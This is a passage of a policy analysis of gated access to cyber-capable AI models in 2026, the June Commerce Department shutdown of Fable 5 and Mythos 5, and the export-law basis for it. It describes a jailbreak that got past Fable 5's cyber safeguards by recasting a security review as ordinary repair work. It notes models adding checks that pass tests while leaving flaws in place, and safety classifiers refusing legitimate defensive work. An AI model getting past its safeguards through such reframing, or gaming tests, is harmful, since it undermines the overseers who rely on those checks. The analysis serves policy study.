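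Distillation trains a copy of a model on the original's answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign companies of distilling American models without permission, but said the copies don't perform as well as the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cyber skill as a counterexample.

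Vetted access may hinder distillation where it matters most. A rival can copy only the answers it can get, and the public version of Claude blocks advanced hacking requests. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did well on standard benchmarks but badly on exploits. In tests by NIST's CAISI, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in 41 attempts. The most cyber-capable models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average.

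If The Decoder is right, vetting slows competitors as well as criminals. But the effect did not last long, since Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks a few months later. A developer can also teach a model to hack without copying anyone. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

### What defenders did with the time

Outsiders can't see much of what Glasswing's members fixed. Fasano and colleagues credit the project with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures come from companies with an interest in the project's success, and outsiders can't check most of them.

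Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, leaves a better record. Anthropic (2026) scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and publishes a running count. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
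| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The rows do not form a neat funnel, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew a much harsher conclusion from a second Anthropic record, a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn leaves 5,276. Of those, Anthropic had not yet reported 193, had reported 4,866 that were still open, and had marked 217 as fixed.

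About 4% of the flaws were fixed (217 out of 217 + 4,866). Including the 193 unreported flaws barely changes this share. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but that counts tens of thousands of unchecked candidates as unfixed flaws.

Anthropic's count of patches gives a rate three times as high, 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two records and found that the 217 are part of the 629. Maintainers have released fixes for the rest, but the ledger does not yet mark them as fixed. This is probably because Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only after the disclosure window, the period in which the maintainer can work on a fix before the details become public.

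The trend also depends on which record is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. In May, according to a copy of the dashboard text posted at Openwall (2026), maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Since then, the number of reports has tripled and the share patched has doubled, so patching has continued, though slowly.

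VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic itself had entered twice. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence for this complaint by identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

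Whichever rate is used, it doesn't measure how much safer anyone is. It leaves out what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fix in their own products. It counts a flaw reported last week the same as one reported in April, and more than half of the ledger's entries were new since September. It also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one, and severity is disputed. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Finally, a released patch protects only the people who install it.

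The number of attacks is also an unclear measure of safety. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the CVE register to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic oversold the danger, but one would also expect a low number if the fixes had arrived in time.

Around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws, while the ledger listed 2,096 that Anthropic had reported and nobody had marked fixed. In the part of the project that outsiders can see, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when vetted users lost their head start.

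### Why fixing is slower than finding

A model can produce candidate flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidates in six months, of which staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. The service lets projects request free scans and sort the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

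This moves the bottleneck to maintainers, who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had worked through 34 by early November, Poireault writes. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and Stenberg confirmed six as low severity. These results are compatible with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed flaws are real, because that rate covers only flaws that outside firms checked and includes real bugs that maintainers do not think are worth fixing. But maintainers' time is the scarce resource, and a rate defined this way overstates how well Anthropic uses it.

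Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which has reported 120 in 15 projects, 80% of which have been fixed. Cornelißen attributes the difference to having somebody check each flaw and attach proof before a maintainer sees it. The sample is small and Cornelißen is describing their own project, but the result suggests that a developer could get more flaws fixed during a short head start by sending fewer, better reports.

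AI could write the patches too, but it is not yet reliable at this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex, serious flaws. Both models ran with the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get. They rarely produced a patch that closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Vetted users now have newer models, so the result may already be out of date.

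Even a good patch can help attackers until users receive it. Open-source projects usually publish the fix in their code first, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It broke all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. A user would have had files stolen just by opening the attacker's web page.

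This result has limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 building and testing the setup, and the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Chrome failed. Even so, the result means defenders have to use their lead to find flaws, write patches and get users to install them before attackers have a model that can read the patches. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise argues that trusted access helps only if defenders can also prioritise flaws quickly and fix them effectively.

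### Who gets left out, and who decides

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer of the security firm Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits on access widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Z.ai made a similar point when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented open weights as a way to get defensive tools to small security teams and open-source developers, instead of leaving those tools to a few closed-model companies.

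Defenders of vetting can reply that small organisations mostly run other people's software, so they benefit from fixes without using the model themselves. This is a good reply for shared software, but it doesn't cover a hospital's badly configured network or a program written only for the hospital's own use. Organisations also still have to install the patches. IAPS researchers wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organisations that need it most. Both companies have since opened their programmes to more applicants. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still see fixing vulnerabilities, rather than finding them, as what holds defenders back.

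Allied countries have a related worry. Glasswing has members abroad, but the model runs on servers under American control, and those members lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else in June 2026. A foreign agency that relies on such a model for its defences depends on decisions by the US government as well as the developer. Open weights do not carry this risk, which is an argument for them even among people who fear their misuse.

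Vetting also lets a developer give some companies an advantage over their competitors, as Glasswing's first list did among security vendors. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes developers as gatekeepers of strategically important technology whose commercial incentives may not match the public interest. A developer may also choose badly because it lacks information. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that developers lack the government's classified information about threats, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved than large technology companies.

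The best argument for letting the developer choose who got access in April was speed, because it already knew what the model could do and no public body had a list ready. That justifies a hurried first list, but after several months it is a weak excuse for selecting members without published criteria. Anthropic's October rules are an improvement because they state what an applicant must prove. Government involvement would address some of the remaining objection to company control, but it would raise new questions about favouritism.

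Security professionals complain about classifiers that refuse legitimate work, and the problem is worst in an emergency. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The same article describes tests in which that model refused none of the hacking tasks. Vetting is meant to spare defenders such refusals, but it only helps people who were vetted beforehand. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* therefore advises every company that defends software to get a verified account before its next incident. It reports that some applicants have been approved within a business day, but even that is slow during a break-in.

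Restricting access also makes the developer's claims hard to check. Outside researchers cannot freely test the model, and they cannot see which program a flaw affects until its disclosure window closes. Garrity found that Anthropic's separate lists gave different totals for CVE entries.

Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each flaw in the ledger, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the code, but changing one letter of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not rewritten them. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that the original description was right, and this check does not cover the roughly 30,000 candidates outside the ledger. Bodies such as AISI provide the outside check on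 the model itself, and they can test it with some of the safeguards off.

### Biology has no patch

The head-start argument relies on a property peculiar to software: when a defender finds a flaw, the maintainer can write a single fix that protects every machine that installs it. If a scientist uses a model to work out how a virus could spread more easily, nobody becomes less vulnerable to that virus. A vaccine or drug might follow, but it would need trials, factories and a dose for each person, and five months is a short lead for that.

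The purpose of vetted access in biology is therefore to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it while letting legitimate researchers continue their work. A delay is useful even if defenders do nothing with it, because each month of delay is a month without the hazard. In cybersecurity, if defenders don't use their head start to fix flaws, the first attacker with an equally capable tool can still exploit all of them.

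Network defenders keep their patches when an equally capable open-weight model comes out, but in biology the protection from restricting access mostly ends at that point. What remains is any general defences built in the meantime, such as better outbreak detection or faster vaccine production. This difference makes denial by default, the strictest of IAPS's approaches, easier to defend for the most dangerous biological questions than for hacking. It also makes publishing a model's weights a more serious step.

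It is much less certain how long a lead in biology would last. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other skills. The Next Web, citing the non-profit SaferAI, reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading American models on both biological and cyber tasks, and that it also refused none of the dual-use biology questions. Biology does have one safeguard that software lacks, because a person with a dangerous recipe still needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them, whereas an exploit works as soon as somebody runs it.

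## What happened when the US government pulled a deployed model in June 2026?

Anthropic decided when to release Fable 5 to the public and, in consultation with the government, who could use Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department overrode the company, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic or Amazon, all of whom had a stake in the outcome.

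### Distrust before the launch

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. The two sides then disagreed about who could use Mythos Preview. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration then threatened export controls. Anthropic cut off the firm's access, though a source close to the company said it had not been threatened. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

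The accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic announced its plans several times and the government did not object. Sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear the release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That order was a week old, and agencies had until August to write its procedures, so nobody had defined what counted as an approval or an objection.

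### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past some of its cyber safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon say he mentioned the finding and the officials suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

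An official says the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says that on a 1 p.m. call the government cited a "national security threat", gave no details and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. On the source's timeline, that deadline passed almost three hours before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, though some accounts say the letter set the deadline.

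The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not say why. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

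US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

This looks like a partial recall that became total only because of one company's technical limits, but a US official gave Axios a different account in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said that Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions to warn him that the letter was coming. When Amodei called back that night, having realised that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government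 wanted a complete shutdown and used a rule about foreigners to get it.

### What did the bypass expose?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", set out the government's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking skills. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable and insisted that any such bypass was serious.

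Anthropic called the bypass narrow. On 12 June it said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its 30 June account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then tried the same tasks on other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

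Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She describes the research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris thought the model was doing exactly what defenders need.

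Her review supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers did. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Officials reportedly regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't change what the paper contains. Her conclusion that there was nothing to worry about is less well supported. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

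The government's case is stronger given that Fable 5's safeguards were restricting an exceptionally capable hacking model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Since a reworded request got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of launch, a more dangerous request might later get past them too. But that concern is about a future jailbreak. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had already unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, but they gave no evidence, and both Moussouris's review and Anthropic's tests contradict their claim.

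The bypass also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations that already had looser safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. A worry about who was on the access list would explain this better. Semafor's source said the White House acted partly out of fear of China-linked access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed Fable. Sacks denied that earlier quarrels played any part, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

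It is unclear how much testing the government did before it acted. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any tests before the order must have been quick.

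CAISI's view has been reported second-hand in two accounts. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios says CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more. Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be the strongest in the industry and still let through a technique the government wants to block.

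### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks said Amodei had declined to fix the bypass or pull the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*). People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything. They say the first call was a demand to take the model down, with no details to work from. An official said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

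The accounts agree on the main events more than they seem to. The government asked Anthropic to take the model down, Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, and the model stayed up until the letter came. Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Even if it lacked the details it needed to repair the fault, it could have paused Fable 5 for a day or two while it checked. Anthropic judged this unnecessary, and its later tests suggest it was right about the severity, but it was about to sell shares to the public and so had an obvious interest in reaching that judgement.

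### Negotiation and return

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the weekend, and by Sunday senior technical staff were in Washington. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider impossible with current models. On Thursday Politico reported a more achievable plan for the two sides to restore access and agree on how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak.

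Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards. The government had in effect adopted vetted access and begun choosing the users itself.

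On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him attributing the decision to a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product ends up with the wrong people. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and developer platform the next day, more than 18 days after it became unavailable. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to follow. Some Mythos 5 users had to wait longer; Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing members, including those abroad.

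Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had made three commitments, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

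Anthropic's announcement of the same day goes into more detail:

- A new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.
- Government evaluators will get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. They can also test its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
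- The government will see Anthropic's reports on attackers before publication.
- Anthropic will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.
- A new team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and outside researchers can submit the bypasses they find through a new programme.

The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers a single technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle the next one. Moussouris had predicted that any fix for the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. She was partly right, since Anthropic could block the technique only by refusing more legitimate work.

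Anthropic calls the industry standard voluntary, but it made all these promises to a department that had just taken its best product off the market. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

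### What the shutdown cost

The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed up, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The lasting harm to customers is uncertainty about future access. Five Democratic senators warned in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) that customers who can't predict whether a model will stay available may avoid building it into important work. Companies with international staff face another problem. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that a broad ban on foreign nationals can split security teams, slow patching and push people into workarounds that are harder to see.

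Vetted defenders lost more. The organisations on Lutnick's list were without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and foreign members of Glasswing for longer. Two weeks was roughly a tenth of the five months before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. After the model returned, Moussouris argued in a second post for Luta Security that attackers had kept using GPT-5.5 and other models.

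Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders already used others for the same work. The second claim weakens the first, because losing Fable 5 for a few weeks did little harm if other models are nearly as good. A serious loss would mean the model had a special ability that officials might reasonably want to guard. The letter is more convincing on the specific bypass, which its signers said they could reproduce with several other models.

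Some signers worried more about how developers would respond. If the government can pull a model because it helps find flaws, a cautious company may remove that ability, and defenders would lose it even without an order. The order affected other companies within two weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought optimal.

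Allied governments learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight without being told why. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister now running for president, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The State of AI reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the case before the G7 summit in mid-June as a warning about relying on American technology.

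The order was also at odds with other American policy. A week earlier, the administration had issued a national security memorandum under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. It then made Anthropic disable a model for US allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order baffling because the same administration had been loosening controls on sales of advanced chips to China.

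The five senators fear that companies and governments will turn to Chinese models instead. They point out that the share price of one Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence because they do not show that the suspension caused the rise. Their other example is stronger. The victim of a July break-in by OpenAI's models had to investigate it with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. But those models refused because of their safeguards, and the government had demanded stricter safeguards in June.

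### The missing playbook

*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay published by Just Security and Tech Policy Press, argues that the government was willing to shut down a model but had no settled procedure for deciding when to do so. In January 2025 the administration had scrapped a Biden-era order that directed the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results, which might have revealed such risks earlier. The essay argues that without a binding framework, Washington can withdraw access case by case, and people will suspect officials of favouring some companies for personal or political reasons.

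Kessler's testimony supports part of this. BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Legal scholars disagree about whether export control law reaches this far. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need their formal sign-off, and this one had no interagency review. Many agencies joined the later negotiations, when the model was already offline.

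Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what analysis had preceded the order and how Anthropic's models differed from those the government had left alone. In their August letter, the senators also asked about notice, technical evidence, deadlines and appeals.

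Few of these critics object to the power itself. The senators accept that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. Two days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models after third-party testing, and Anthropic repeated this in its statement on the night of the shutdown. Some commentators thought the company had brought the trouble on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering".

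There is a serious case for acting fast. If the bypass had been as bad as Sacks said, attackers could have used every extra hour to collect working exploits, and no later order could have taken those back. A mistaken shutdown of a hosted model loses the developer money and trust, but the developer can switch the model on again. Officials could not be sure on Friday afternoon how bad the bypass was, and the company telling them not to worry was selling the model. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also defended the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

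This argument justifies a pause of a few days, but not withholding the reasons from the company that had to fix the fault, or taking Mythos 5 from vetted defenders and allies whose access did not depend on the safeguards in question. Officials could have acted quickly and still gathered evidence. The most useful test was to run Amazon's requests on models already on sale, which would have shown whether Fable 5 was giving attackers anything new. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the NSA run this test whenever someone reports a jailbreak, so that officials know how serious it is before they choose a response.

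## Did export control law give the government that power?

The Commerce Department based its order on export control law, which clearly applies if a company sends a model's weights abroad. It is doubtful whether the law also applies when a foreigner types a prompt and an American server returns an answer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies since 2009 that this kind of remote use was not an export. No court ruled on the question because the department withdrew the controls first.

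### How a letter binds one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch restrict exports of dual-use items to protect national security. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a set of rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence, depending on where they are going and who will use them. BIS usually changes the EAR by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter.

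An "is informed" letter, the kind Anthropic received, is quicker because it takes effect at once. It is also confidential and binds only the company that receives it, so competitors with similar products have no new duty and may not know it exists. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the text of the June letter four days after Anthropic received it.

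Such letters make sense when officials learn that a shipment may reach the wrong buyer and a public rule would take months. BIS has sent them to the chip maker Nvidia about sales to China. But HSF Kramer warns that BIS's growing use of them makes the law volatile, because BIS can reverse a letter as quickly as it sends one. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's letter applied until BIS revised or rescinded it, and that Anthropic could meanwhile apply for licences through the bureau's ordinary online portal. According to S&P Global, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

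The lack of public consultation did not by itself make the letter unlawful. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions. A company that wants to fight a letter therefore mostly has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Whether BIS exceeded its powers here depends on the two grounds Lutnick cited and on what counts as an export.

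### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick first cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that finds unknown security flaws could reasonably count as one. The provision also fits the use of a letter, because interim controls can include informing a person that they need a licence.

The weak point is how the government decides that something is an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that § 4817 requires before it identified the two models as emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it had skipped them. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters need no interagency review.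 That may be true of such letters in general, but it only partly answers the question, because Lutnick had chosen a ground with its own procedure.

The second ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, confirms that Lutnick gave this reason. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the fear had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

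The order covered every foreign person, which under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the order's grounds to require a licence for all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

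The government could argue that a ban limited to the named countries would be easy to evade, because a spy in Beijing can open an account through a company in London. That is a fair reason to go somewhat beyond the list, but it doesn't explain why the order covered an allied government's testers or Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities were not in doubt.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

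The letter defined two kinds of transaction as exports: sending or taking the model out of the country, and releasing it to a foreign person. The second comes from the deemed-export rule in 15 C.F.R. § 734.13. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the designs never leave the United States. The rule applies only to a "release" of "technology" or source code, so the government has to identify what technology a Fable user receives.

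Rozenshtein considers three possible answers: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the part of a model that export control law covers most easily. Emailing them abroad would be an export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But if the model is hosted, controlling the weights would restrict only the foreign staff who handle them, and Rozenshtein points out that these staff may include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

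The government's case for controlling the model's outputs is stronger than it first appears. The 2018 Act defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the control list covers some tools for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 wrote the missing part of such a tool for someone in Moscow, that person would receive controlled information in the ordinary sense, just as if an American programmer had sent it.

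This theory can justify restricting some answers, but most of what a model writes has nothing to do with a controlled item. The EAR also define technology more narrowly than the Act, using "required" instead of "necessary". Required information is information peculiarly responsible for the features that make an item controlled. Lutnick's letter also did not rely on the models' outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To extend the theory to a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

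The letter therefore depends mainly on the third candidate, that access to a running model is itself an export. BIS's past opinions weigh against that view. In 2009 the bureau advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It issued another opinion, on deemed exports, in 2011 and reaffirmed its position in 2014. As the law firm Wiley summarises the position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it remotely is not exporting, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. This describes customers' access to Fable 5 well, unless an answer contains controlled technology. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

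BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights or source code.

### The government's likely replies

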